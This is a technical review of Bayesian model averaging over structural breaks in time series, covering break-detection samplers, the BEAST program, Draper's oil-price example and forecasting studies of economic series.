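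Exact recursions avoid the long list altogether when the regimes have separate, independent parameters. The marginal likelihood of a set of break dates is then the product of the marginal likelihoods of its regimes, and many sets share the same regimes. A series of 120 observations has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of breaks but only 7,260 possible regimes. Let P(s, t) be the marginal likelihood of the observations from s to t as a single regime, and let h be the prior probability of a break between any two neighbours. If Q(t) is the probability of all the observations from t to the end, given that a regime starts at t, then

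Q(t) = P(t, n)(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵗ + Σₛ P(t, s)(1 − h)ˢ⁻ᵗ h Q(s + 1)

where s runs from t to n − 1. The first term covers the case of no further break, and each term in the sum covers the case where the next break comes just after s. The program starts with the last observation and works backwards, and Q(1) is the marginal likelihood of the whole series summed over every possible set of breaks. It can then draw sets of breaks directly from their exact posterior probabilities. Paul Fearnhead developed this method in a 2006 paper, and Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, trace closed-form recursions of this kind to Barry and Hartigan in 1993. In this simple form the recursion can handle jumps but not kinks, because each line in a joined trend has to start where the previous one ended.

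Siddhartha Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998) treats the regime as a hidden state. The regimes are numbered, and at every step the series either stays in its regime or moves to the next, never back. The model is estimated by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a long sequence of random steps visits each possibility in proportion to its posterior probability. The steps alternate between drawing the parameters given the regimes and drawing the regimes given the parameters. Each run fixes the number of breaks, so the analyst repeats it for different numbers and compares their marginal likelihoods. These are calculated with Chib's identity at one chosen set of parameter values, and Bauwens and Rombouts (2009), in *On Marginal Likelihood Computation in Change-Point Models*, found in simulations that the estimate is robust to that choice.

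Other samplers move between structures within a single run. If marginal likelihoods are easy to compute, the sampler only needs to track the structure. If the kink is currently at year 6, the sampler might propose moving it to year 5. Year 5 has 0.76 times the posterior probability of year 6, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.76, and it always accepts the move back. Over a long run, the time it spends at each date is proportional to that date's weight.

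When the marginal likelihood has no simple formula, the sampler has to sample the parameters as well as the model, as Peter Green's reversible-jump method (1995) does. To go from a straight line to a line with a kink, the sampler draws a random value for the change in slope, adds it to the current parameters, and accepts or rejects the enlarged model with a probability that corrects for how it drew the value. The reverse move deletes the change in slope. The random draw makes up for the difference in the number of parameters, so each move exactly reverses the other. Clyde and George report that these samplers work adequately but can be hard to tune, and that the share of time spent at each model may converge very slowly to that model's probability.

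Breakpoints make this worse. Berlind and colleagues explain that the dates of several breaks are highly correlated, so a sampler that changes one date at a time often gets stuck. Their method combines several models with one break each, fits each to what the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the results settle. It approximates the posterior and gives a credible set for each break, the smallest set of dates whose probabilities add up to a chosen level such as 95%. For the kink in the eleven-year series, the 95% credible set contains all seven dates. Berlind and colleagues cite an earlier rule that reports a break only if the set covers at most half the series. They consider that rule too lenient, but even it would not report a break here.

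López-Gómez, Gómez-Rubio and García-Donato (2026), in *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation*, speed up the sampler by using a fast approximation for each marginal likelihood and fitting a model only the first time the sampler proposes it. They tested this on the yearly number of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, with one possible change in the average rate. The most probable date was 1891, with a probability of 0.233 from the sampler and 0.234 from full enumeration of the 112 possible years. The date was this uncertain even though the average rate fell from 3.1 disasters a year to 0.9.

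Fitting every model was easy in that example, so the sampler saved nothing. In a larger one, with 2,380 models of cancer cases around polluting factories, the sampler still had to fit 81% to 89% of the models. Only 23 to 47 of the 2,380 models, depending on the prior, held 95% of the probability. The probability that no factory mattered also varied with the prior, from 0.04 to 0.14.

### BEAST

BEAST (Bayesian Estimator of Abrupt change, Seasonality, and Trend) is a program that applies BMA to breakpoints. Zhao, Wulder and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting change-point, trend, and seasonality in satellite time series data*, developed it for satellite measurements of vegetation, where different algorithms often gave conflicting accounts of the same series. It splits a series into a trend, a seasonal cycle and noise:

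Xₜ = Tₜ + Cₜ + εₜ

The trend Tₜ consists of separate flat or straight pieces, which need not join. The seasonal part Cₜ repeats with a period P that the user supplies, such as a year. Within a regime it is a sum of waves:

Cₜ = Σₗ [aₗ sin(2πlt/P) + bₗ cos(2πlt/P)]

where l runs from 1 to L. One wave gives a smooth rise and fall, and more waves allow sharper shapes, such as a rapid greening in spring. The seasonal part has its own breakpoints, so a farmer's switch to another crop can change the cycle without changing the trend. A structure in BEAST is therefore the number and dates of the trend breaks, the number and dates of the seasonal breaks, and the number of waves in each seasonal regime. The slopes, levels and wave heights are parameters.

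*Bayesian Change-Point Detection and Time Series Decomposition* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the software manual, describes the default priors. Each number of trend breaks from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Breaks must be a minimum distance apart and, unless the user changes the margins, at least that far from either end of the series. The program also estimates from the data how widely to spread the prior on the coefficients, separately for the trend and the seasonal part, which reduces the risk of the Lindley–Bartlett paradox.

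By default, BEAST gives each number of breaks from 0 to 10 the same prior probability, 1/11, so the prior odds are 10 to 1 that the trend has broken at least once. A recent version has a setting λ that makes the prior for k breaks proportional to exp[λ(k + 1)]. Setting λ to about −0.7 would halve the probability with each extra break and give "no break" a prior probability of about one half.

The sampler starts with some structure and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or moving a breakpoint. It accepts or rejects each proposal according to how well the new structure explains the data and how probable it was beforehand. By default it runs three chains for a total of 120,600 steps and keeps 24,000 structures. Users can replace the full Bayesian calculation with weights based on BIC, AIC or several variants. The BIC option uses the same formula as the one used for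 the eleven-year series.

BEAST's main output is the probability of a break at each date, which is the share of the sampled structures that have a break there. It also reports the probability of each number of breaks, and it averages the trend over all the sampled structures. The averaged trend can be a smooth curve even though each structure's trend is made of straight pieces. The manual warns against reading only the highest peak. A window of five dates with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0 has a higher peak than one with 0.1, 0.2, 0.21, 0.2 and 0.1, but a break somewhere in the second window is more likely, because its probabilities add up to 0.81.

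Zhao and colleagues tested BEAST on simulated series and on data from two satellite systems, and reported that it detected breaks, seasonality and trends reliably. In *Mapping fine-scale human disturbances in a working landscape with Landsat time series*, Hu, Toman and colleagues (2021) applied BEAST to satellite images of a 380 km² watershed in Ohio from 2000 to 2017, with one series of vegetation greenness for each 30-metre square. Each series had 443 time points, of which 56% were missing on average.

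The area had 51 sites where companies had cleared land on known dates to drill for gas. BEAST found an abrupt change within 60 days of the start of work at 45 of them, or 88%. Within a site, however, it found a change in that window in only about 13 of 21 squares on average. On 254 squares picked at random, it correctly distinguished disturbed from undisturbed land 77% of the time. Its fitted curves explained 91% of the variation in the series, but this measures their match to the data used to fit them, so it is little evidence about overfitting. The researchers judged the detection rate comparable to that of a conventional method, which had found 90% of complete and 77% of partial forest cuts in earlier work. The sites and disturbances were different, so the comparison can't show whether averaging improved detection.

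### Economic series

Check and Piger (2021), in *Structural Breaks in U.S. Macroeconomic Time Series*, used BMA on autoregressions of American economic series, averaging over the number of past values in the model, the number of breaks, and which parameters change at each break. The number of possible models grows quickly with the number of breaks. Suppose a model can have 1 to 5 past values, and a break at any of 100 dates can change the level, the autoregressive coefficients, the noise variance or any combination of them. There are then 3,500 possible models with one break and about 1.2 million with two.

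Check and Piger found breaks in the noise variance of nearly every kind of series. They also found strong evidence that the persistence of price inflation had changed, and some evidence that the trend growth of production had slowed. For most series, no single structure dominated, and they concluded that economists should question the usual practice of selecting one model with breaks and basing every conclusion on it.

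A change in the noise variance hardly affects the central forecast, but the forecast interval should reflect the noise in the current regime. Slower trend growth affects the central forecast, and the effect increases at longer horizons.

Chib and Smith (2025), in *Structural breaks, model uncertainty and factor selection*, studied a case where the relevant variables can change at a break. They used monthly returns from 1963 to 2023 on the six Fama–French factors, which are portfolios that capture returns shared by many stocks, such as the return of the whole market or the difference in returns between small and large companies. If some factors account for the average returns on the others, investors and researchers need only those factors. Six factors have 63 non-empty subsets, and the best subset may differ between regimes.

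For each possible set of break dates, Chib and Smith average the marginal likelihood over every pairing of subsets across the regimes. With one break at τ, J subsets, and m₁(j) and m₂(k) as the marginal likelihoods of subset j before the break and subset k after it, this is

p(x | τ) = (1/J²) Σⱼ Σₖ m₁(j) m₂(k)

Three breaks create four regimes, each with 63 possible subsets, giving more than 15 million combinations. Because the regimes are independent once the break dates are fixed, the sum over these combinations equals the product of the four regimes' averages over their 63 subsets. The method then picks the dates with the highest marginal likelihood and the best subset within each regime, so it averages over subsets to find the breaks but chooses a single model in the end.

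The published paper finds breaks in 1982, 1998 and 2009. Before 1998, the best model has five or six factors, and afterwards it has two. An analyst who fitted one model to all 60 years would keep factors that once mattered but no longer do. An earlier version, *Factor Selection and Structural Breaks* (Chib and Smith, 2024), uses its own dates and also finds more factors over the whole history, four, than in the last regime, which has only the market and a factor for company profitability.

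That earlier version used the same factors and months but placed the breaks in 1975, 1995 and 2005. It gave March 1975 a probability of about 50% as the date of the first break and put almost all the remaining probability within the same year. The later version moved that break by seven years. The posterior distribution of a break date depends on the priors and the list of structures considered, so it can be very narrow and still shift by years when the analysis changes. The earlier version also allowed at most three breaks and found three, so a fourth might have scored higher. Both versions find a move to a model with fewer factors, and this result is better supported than any of the dates.

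## How does uncertainty about structure reach the forecast?

The weights from Bayesian model averaging affect the width of a forecast as well as its centre, because differences between the structures' forecasts add to the variance.

### Variance within and between structures

Let structure i have posterior probability πᵢ, and let its own forecast have mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. The averaged forecast has mean μ̄ = Σᵢ πᵢμᵢ. For any outcome y,

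y − μ̄ = (y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − μᵢ)², (μᵢ − μ̄)² and a cross term, 2(y − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ̄). If structure i is right, y − μᵢ is zero on average, so the cross term is too. The expected squared distance between y and μ̄ is then vᵢ + (μᵢ − μ̄)². Weighting this by the probability of each structure gives

Var(y | x) = Σᵢ πᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

The sum of πᵢvᵢ is the within-structure variance, which combines the noise and parameter terms of the identity in the first section. The sum of πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)² is the between-structure variance. Draper calls this calculation a "model uncertainty audit".

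If we choose the single structure S*, the mean forecast μ̄ is the forecast from S*, so the between-structure variance is zero even if the rejected structures gave very different forecasts.

With two structures, the between-structure variance simplifies to π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)². It is largest when the structures are equally probable, and is then a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. For the firm's orders a year ahead, an even split gave a between-structure variance of 33.6. If one structure had a probability of 90%, the variance would still be 12. When two structures imply different slopes, the gap grows in proportion to the horizon, so the between-structure variance grows with the square of the horizon.

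The averaged distribution can have two peaks, which its variance does not show. For the firm's orders, the constant level forecasts 101 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the line forecasts 112.6 with a standard deviation of 7.3. With equal weights, the distribution has a tall peak near 101, a low, wide one near 113 and a dip near 107. The averaged forecast is 106.8, almost at the bottom of the dip. It still has the smallest expected squared error, but a manager planning next year's stock would do better to look at the whole distribution.

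### The eleven-year series at year 16

The eight structures for the eleven-year series were a straight line and seven lines with a single kink each, at years 3 to 9. Least squares gives an approximate forecast variance for each structure. The straight line's residual sum of squares is 3.247. Dividing by 9, the number of observations minus the two estimated coefficients, gives a noise variance of 0.361. At year 16, error in the fitted line adds 1.0 times the noise variance, so the forecast variance is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.85. For the kink at year 6, the noise variance is 2.120/8, or 0.265, and estimation error adds 2.9 times that, which gives a forecast standard deviation of 1.01.

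| Structure | Probability | Forecast | Standard deviation | Adds to variance within | Adds to variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.41 | 20.5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Kink at year 3 | 0.03 | 20.9 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Kink at year 4 | 0.11 | 21.3 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Kink at year 5 | 0.14 | 21.6 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Kink at year 6 | 0.19 | 22.0 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
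| Kink at year 7 | 0.05 | 21.9 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Kink at year 8 | 0.04 | 22.1 | 1.64 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Kink at year 9 | 0.03 | 22.5 | 2.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The averaged forecast of 21.3 has a total variance of 1.52, or a standard deviation of 1.23. Differences between structures contribute about 0.44 to that variance. Averaging also raises the variance within structures to 1.09, above that of either the line or the kink at year 6 alone. Much of the increase comes from the late kinks, which base the final slope on very few readings. The kink at year 9 has only 3% of the probability but contributes 15% of the within-structure variance.

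If the weights are right, a forecaster who chooses the line gets a forecast that is too low and a variance that is too small. The forecast of 20.5 is 0.7 below the averaged forecast, so its expected squared error is 1.52 plus 0.7², or about 2.04. The reported variance is 0.72, about a third of that. The line's 95% interval, 18.9 to 22.2, would contain the outcome only about 78% of the time.

Disagreement between structures matters more further ahead.

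| Source of variance | Year 12 | Year 16 | Year 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parameters | 0.21 | 0.76 | 6.39 |
| Structure | 0.08 | 0.44 | 4.35 |
| Total | 0.62 | 1.52 | 11.06 |
| Standard deviation, average | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3.33 |
| Standard deviation, line alone | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.56 |

Choosing the line understates the forecast's standard deviation by less than a tenth for next year and by more than half for twenty years ahead.

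These widths depend on the priors, as the weights do. With the ten-times-wider prior on the change in slope, the kink had a probability of only 0.12, and the standard deviation at year 16 would be 0.98. The calculation also treats the estimated noise variances as exact, which makes all the widths a little too small.

### The price of oil in 1986

Draper's main example is a set of oil price forecasts that left out most of the uncertainty. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran each of ten leading econometric models under 12 scenarios, or sets of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth.

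The group described one of these, the reference scenario, as a "plausible median case". Its summary report warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast, but focused on this scenario. It concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

Under the reference scenario, the ten models gave an average price of about $39 a barrel for 1986. The spread between the models implied a 90% band from $27 to $51. Other institutions published similar forecasts, and governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion worldwide based on them. The actual price in 1986 was about $13.

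The band included disagreement between the ten models but gave no weight to the 11 scenarios other than the reference one. It also left out the error each model could make even with correct inputs. Draper recalculated the forecast with both kinds of uncertainty included, using only information available in 1980.

He gave the ten models equal weights. He set the scenario probabilities using his own judgement, based on how many unusual conditions each scenario required. The reference scenario got 0.32, scenarios with one unusual condition got 0.08 each, and those with more got 0.04 each. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ten models' forecasts for 1986 under some of the scenarios.

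| Scenario | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.32 | $39 | $8 |
| Low economic growth | 0.08 | $34 | $7 |
| Demand responds little to price | 0.08 | $54 | $22 |
| Drop in OPEC production | 0.04 | $82 | $44 |
| Drop in OPEC production and demand responds little to price | 0.04 | $121 | $67 |
| Optimistic | 0.04 | $29 | $5 |

The working group had not estimated how far off each model's forecast might be even under the right scenario. For this predictive error, Draper tried standard deviations from 5% to 30% of the forecast and used 25% for his main result. He then simulated 100,000 prices, which had a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30.

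| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Between models, given the scenario | 363 | 41% |
| Predictive error, given both | 178 | 20% |

The group's reference forecasts showed only the disagreement between models, and they understated even that, because the models disagreed far more under the extreme scenarios. The variance between models was 64 in the reference scenario, compared with an average of 363 across all 12 scenarios.

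Draper's distribution put 90% of the probability between $20 and $92, and its 1% quantile was $14, so the actual price of $13 still fell in the lowest 1%. The density at $13 was about one eighteenth of its peak. Averaging was nevertheless a large improvement, because the original band, if read as a normal distribution, gives a price of $13 or less a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000. Draper argues that $13 was at least no longer out of the question, and that investors who had seen this distribution would have hedged more.

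But averaging widened the forecast mostly in the wrong direction. The upper end of the 90% range rose from $51 to $92, while the lower end fell only from $27 to $20. The scenario with a mean of $121 had a probability of 4% but accounted for over 60% of the variance between scenarios. No scenario had a mean below $29, so only the lower tails of the scenarios' forecasts gave any probability to prices near $13.

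An averaged distribution gives substantial probability only to outcomes that are plausible under at least one structure on the list. Changing the weights helps little if all the structures' forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Draper tried two other sets of scenario probabilities, including one that cut the reference scenario's probability to 0.20, and reached similar conclusions.

To build the list, Draper recommends adding structures that are reasonably probable and whose forecasts differ substantially from those of the best one. He calls this "staking out the corners in model space". In the oil case, that would have meant looking for a plausible scenario with a collapse in prices as well as the one with a production cut. He also suggests checking the weights against history by forecasting from various past dates as if each were the present, then adjusting the prior weights until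 the forecast distributions match what happened.

### Breaks after the forecast date

Every structure for the eleven-year series assumes that the latest slope will continue to year 31. That is hard to reconcile with a 0.59 probability that the slope has already changed once in eleven years. Averaging over past break dates accounts for uncertainty about the current slope, but it assigns zero probability to a future change.

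A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the slope has a 5% chance of changing each year, and each change is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the size of the estimated change at year 6. A change that takes effect m years before the target date moves the outcome by m times the change in slope. For a horizon of h years, independent changes therefore add a variance of

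0.05 × 0.4² × (1² + 2² + … + h²)

Future breaks add a variance of 0.44 at year 16, the same as the between-structure variance that year. At year 31 they add 23, about twice the total variance from all the other sources, which raises the standard deviation of the forecast from 3.3 to 5.8. The variance from future breaks grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, while the variance from errors in the current slope grows with the square, so future breaks eventually contribute more.

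The central forecast stays the same in this example because the slope is equally likely to increase or decrease. The 5% and the 0.4 are assumptions. A forecaster needs some way to estimate such numbers, and a single series usually contains few breaks to estimate them from.

### Learning about future breaks from past ones

In Chib's hidden-state model, the series stays in the last regime forever. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, extend the model by letting the series leave that regime and adding two assumptions about the regimes that follow.

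They assume that the coefficients of all regimes, past and future, come from one common normal distribution, and that the sizes of the noise come from another. The program estimates both distributions from the regimes in the data. If past regimes had similar coefficients, the common distribution is narrow and a new regime will probably resemble them. If they differed a lot, the distribution is wide and the coefficients after a new break could take a wide range of values.

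They also assume that a regime continues at each step with a fixed probability q, which can differ between regimes. These probabilities also share a common distribution, estimated from how long past regimes lasted. The estimate of q for the current regime also uses its length so far, so a regime that has lasted a hundred months will have a higher estimated q than one that has just begun.

The forecast is a mixture over what might happen before the target date. For two steps ahead, if q is 0.95 in every regime, there is no new break with probability 0.95², or 90.25%. There is a break before the first step only with probability 4.75%, before the second step only with probability 4.75%, and before both with probability 0.25%. If there is no break, the forecast uses the parameters of the current regime. After a break, the program draws new parameters from the common distribution and continues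 the series with those. With h steps there are 2ʰ possible patterns of breaks, and the forecast is

p(y | x) = qʰ p(y | x, no new break) + Σⱼ P(pattern j) p(y | x, pattern j)

where the sum covers every pattern with at least one break. The weight qʰ shrinks as the horizon grows, so the forecast moves gradually from the current regime towards the common distribution.

### Treasury bill rates

Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They fitted a first-order autoregression to data from July 1947 to December 1997 and forecast each of the next 60 months from that date. The marginal likelihood was highest with six past breaks. The regimes differed mainly in their estimated noise variance, which ranged from about 0.02 in a quiet regime in the early 1960s to 2.5 in a turbulent one that lasted three years.

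The last regime had lasted about 100 months. At the estimated values, the chance of a new break in the following five years was about 50%. The table gives the root mean squared error of the forecasts in percentage points.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One autoregression fitted to all the data | 2.06 |
| All the data, with each month weighted 5% less than the next | 2.04 |
| Last five years only | 2.00 |
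| Current regime, with no new breaks | 1.58 |
| Current regime, with new breaks possible | 1.36 |

About 0.2 of the 0.7 improvement over the autoregression fitted to all the data came from allowing for new breaks. The rest came from dividing the past into regimes whose parameters share a common distribution. Pesaran and colleagues suggest that the method works because it pulls the parameters of a new regime towards values typical of earlier ones.

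Allowing for new breaks also improved the widths of the forecasts, though not in every period. About 10% of outcomes should fall outside the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The share was 35% for the method that assumed no new breaks and 18% for the method that allowed them. From January 2001, when interest rates were falling sharply, the shares were 67% and zero. These figures imply that before 2001 the method that allowed new breaks did worse, with 11 of the 36 months outside its range compared with 5 for the other method.

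All 60 forecasts start from the same month, and interest rates change slowly, so the test effectively covers one episode, in which a break probably occurred. The test shows that the method can help after a break, but not how often it would. The journal version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), again reports that the method forecast Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

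Pesaran and colleagues found that averaging over the number of past breaks gave the same forecast error, to four decimal places, as assuming six breaks. They gave each number from one to seven equal prior probability. Six breaks received 82% of the posterior probability, seven received 18%, and the others almost none.

The models with six and seven breaks describe the current regime in almost the same way and have similar common distributions, so their forecasts nearly coincide and the between-structure term in the variance formula is close to zero. The forecast depended mainly on whether another break would come, and the mixture over future breaks already accounted for that.

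### Where a new regime comes from

Drawing new regimes from a common distribution suits an interest rate that has stayed within a familiar range for decades. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, think it has less merit for time series in general, because the most recent regimes should have the most influence on the next one. In their model, the parameters of a new regime equal those of the previous regime plus a random change:

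θₘ = θₘ₋₁ + uₘ

The data determine the typical size of uₘ. The model becomes the time-varying parameter model, with continuously drifting coefficients, when there is a break at every observation, and it resembles an ordinary breakpoint model when there are only one or two breaks. The data can therefore support anything between the two.

Koop and Potter also change the assumption about how long regimes last. If a regime has the same chance of ending at each step, a shorter length is always more likely than a longer one. They use a Poisson distribution instead, which can make a length of, say, 40 quarters the most likely. The average length differs between regimes, and past regimes give information about future ones.

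Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-point Models*, show that fixing the number of breaks can distort the prior for the most recent break. Suppose an analyst requires exactly two breaks in 100 observations, treating all dates as equally likely for the first break and all later dates as equally likely for the second. The second break then has about a one-third chance of falling on one of the last ten possible dates. The prior therefore favours a short final regime, which is the regime the forecast depends on. Koop and Potter avoid this by letting break dates fall after the end of the data, which also leaves the number of breaks within the sample open.

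Maheu and Gordon (2007), in *Learning, Forecasting and Structural Breaks*, take the opposite view of what can be learned from the past. They define a structural break as a change that nobody could have predicted from past data, so the forecaster sets a prior for the new regime's parameters, which have no connection with earlier regimes. They cite the Korean War, the oil shocks of the 1970s and changes in monetary policy as events that had little in common.

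Their method averages over starting dates. For every date i there is a submodel that uses only the data from i onwards. At each step the forecaster sets a probability λ that a break will come before the next observation, and the forecast is

p(yₜ | past) = (1 − λ) Σᵢ p(yₜ | submodel i) p(submodel i | past) + λ p(yₜ | prior)

After each observation, Bayes' theorem raises the weights of the submodels that forecast it well. The weights determine how much old data to use, so there is no need to decide separately when the break occurred.

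Suppose a series has long had a level of 0 and a noise standard deviation of 1. The forecaster sets λ at 1% and gives a new level a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The next three readings are all 3.

| Readings of 3 so far | Probability that a break has occurred | Next forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.4 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.6 | 1.52 |
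| 3 | 99.9% | 2.9 | 1.26 |

A single reading of 3 could be a rare outlier, so the forecast barely moves but the standard deviation jumps. After a second reading, the forecast moves most of the way to the new level. By the third, the standard deviation is falling again.

Maheu and Gordon found the same pattern in a simulated series of 200 observations whose level fell from 1 to 0.1 at observation 75 and rose to 0.5 at observation 150. The forecast variance jumped after the first break and then shrank, and the method outperformed a model without breaks. The method detected the second break, which was less than half as large, only gradually. In a simulated series without breaks, the method's error was 0.562, only slightly above the 0.560 of the model that correctly assumed none.

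The forecaster can change λ at any time using information from outside the series. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman predicted that the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment, would break down, although it had looked stable in past data. Someone who found his theory persuasive could have raised λ before the break. Without such information, the forecaster can use the method to estimate a constant λ from past data.

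The three ways of drawing a new regime have different consequences for long horizons.

| New regime's parameters | What past regimes contribute | Uncertainty after many new breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from a common distribution | Typical values and their spread | Levels off at the spread of the common distribution |
| Previous regime plus a random change | A starting point and the typical size of a change | Keeps growing, and is twice as large after four breaks as after one |
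| Draws from a fixed prior | Nothing | Equals the spread the forecaster chose |

The assumption also affects how many breaks an analyst finds in the past. In US output growth since 1947, Maheu and Gordon found three periods with different variances: about 1.8 from 1951 to 1962, 1.2 from 1965 to 1984 and 0.40 from 1990 to 2003. Koop and Potter found about 40 volatility regimes in nearly the same series.

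Part of the reason is probably the penalty on small breaks. If a new regime starts from a wide prior unrelated to the old one, the marginal likelihood penalizes each break heavily, so only large changes are worth including. The penalty for a small change is slight if the new regime starts from the previous one. Maheu and Gordon also set λ at 1% a quarter, which implies an average of 25 years between breaks.

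The choice also affected Koop and Potter's forecasts. A model with exactly one break gave a narrower forecast distribution for output growth one quarter ahead than their own model did, because it ruled out another break. For inflation, its distribution was much narrower and centred on a higher value. It had placed its only break near the start of the data and so missed the changes of the 1970s and early 1980s. Koop and Potter did not compare these distributions with later outcomes, so their result shows that the assumption about breaks affects the forecast, but not which model forecasts better. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* finds that structural breaks matter for forecasting most of the series it covers, but that no single way of modelling them is consistently best.

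## Does averaging forecast better than choosing?

The averaged forecast has the smallest expected squared error if its priors and its list of structures are right. Nobody can be sure of that, so researchers test averaging on data held back from fitting. These tests measure either point accuracy or the quality of the whole predictive distribution, and the two measures can rank methods differently.

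For point accuracy, most studies use the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the central forecast. For the distribution, many use the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose two normal forecasts are both centred on 100, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. Their point errors are always the same. If the outcome is 101, the narrow forecast gave it 1.8 times the density that the wide one did, but if the outcome is 108, the wide forecast gave it 200 times as much. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to such outliers:

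CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the outcome, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower scores are better, and a forecast with no spread has a score equal to its absolute error.

### Patients and body fat

Hoeting and colleagues fitted models to part of each data set, predicted the rest, and reported that averaging improved the predictions in their examples. In one example, they used each method to sort 152 held-out patients with cirrhosis, a liver disease, into risk groups. A good method puts the patients who later die in the high-risk group. Draper added standard errors to the results in his published comment.

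| Method | Death rate, high-risk group | Death rate, other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 81% ± 5% | 18% ± 4% |
| Stepwise selection | 75% ± 6% | 19% ± 4% |
| Most probable model alone | 72% ± 6% | 17% ± 4% |

Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He thought that repeating the test over many random splits of the patients would probably make the difference statistically significant, but that it would still be small in practice. In the body-fat example, the regression on all 13 predictors had beaten the standard selection methods on interval coverage, but it did no better than averaging.

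Draper suggested that the gain from averaging depends on the number of observations per candidate predictor. With tens of thousands of observations and a few dozen predictors, searching for a model does little harm to forecasts, so averaging can improve them only slightly. Time series with unknown breakpoints have very few observations per candidate, because every possible date is a candidate. A series of 120 observations has 119 possible dates for a jump.

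### Sixty macroeconomic series

Choosing one model would be easy to defend if one kind of model reliably forecast best. In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015) looked for such a kind using 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. They fitted each model to the data up to 1979, forecast one period and one year ahead, then added one observation and repeated the process to the end of the series.

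Ten of their models allowed for breaks. These included versions of the methods of Pesaran and colleagues and of Koop and Potter, a method by Paolo Giordani and Robert Kohn in which the coefficients and the noise can break separately, and models whose parameters drift at every step. Most of the others were autoregressions, fitted to all the data or to a rolling window of the last three, five or ten years. The table gives the share of series for which a break model forecast best.

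| Series | Horizon | Best on RMSE | Best on log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 quarter | 85% | about 20% |
| Quarterly | 4 quarters | 80% | about 20% |
| Monthly | 1 month | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly | 12 months | 67% | 0% |

The break models' point forecasts were only slightly more accurate. One quarter ahead, the best break model's RMSE was on average 1.3% lower than that of the best model without breaks, a difference that is not statistically significant. The comparison also relies on hindsight, because it picks the best of ten models and the best of seven or nine after the outcomes are known, whereas a forecaster in 1980 could not have known which of the ten to use.

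The simple rolling windows had the best log scores on 21 of the 39 quarterly series one quarter ahead and on most of the monthly series. Since the point forecasts were about equally good, Bauwens and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to the widths of the forecast distributions, though they do not test this. The priors may have contributed, because Bauwens and colleagues deliberately used the same loose prior for every series. Changing that prior lowered the average log score of the Koop and Potter model by up to 13%, but no change of prior moved the average RMSE of the two models they checked by more than about 2%.

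The Giordani and Kohn models had the lowest RMSE for 12 of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and 17 of them four quarters ahead, more than any other kind of model. But their forecasts for a few other series were far from the outcomes, and on average they did worse than the other break models. Bauwens and colleagues did not test averages of the models, though they suggest that break models might improve a combined forecast.

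### Inflation: an average against its most probable member

The cleanest comparison takes the average and the single model from the same pool. *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World* (Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo, 2009) did this for American inflation. Its regressions could include any combination of the four latest inflation rates and 15 economic predictors, such as unemployment, import prices and a survey of consumers' expectations. That makes 524,288 combinations. Each coefficient and the noise variance could break at any quarter.

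They forecast inflation for the current quarter and a year ahead over the period 1980 to 2011, using only data available at the time. The table gives errors relative to those of a benchmark model by James Stock and Mark Watson, in which the trend and volatility of inflation drift over time. A value below 1 means a smaller error than the benchmark's.

| Price index | Forecast for | RMSE: average | RMSE: most probable model | CRPS: average | CRPS: most probable model |
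|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Current quarter | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Consumer spending | A year later | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Whole economy (GDP) | Current quarter | 0.91 | 2.18 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Whole economy (GDP) | A year later | 0.99 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.18 |

Averaging had a lower RMSE than choosing one model in all four rows and a better CRPS in three. Over the whole sample, the most probable model for the current quarter had a posterior probability of only about 0.7% for GDP inflation and 0.6% for consumer spending inflation, so choosing it discarded more than 99% of the probability. For forecasts a year ahead, the top model had a posterior probability of about 5%, and the gap between choosing and averaging was smaller.

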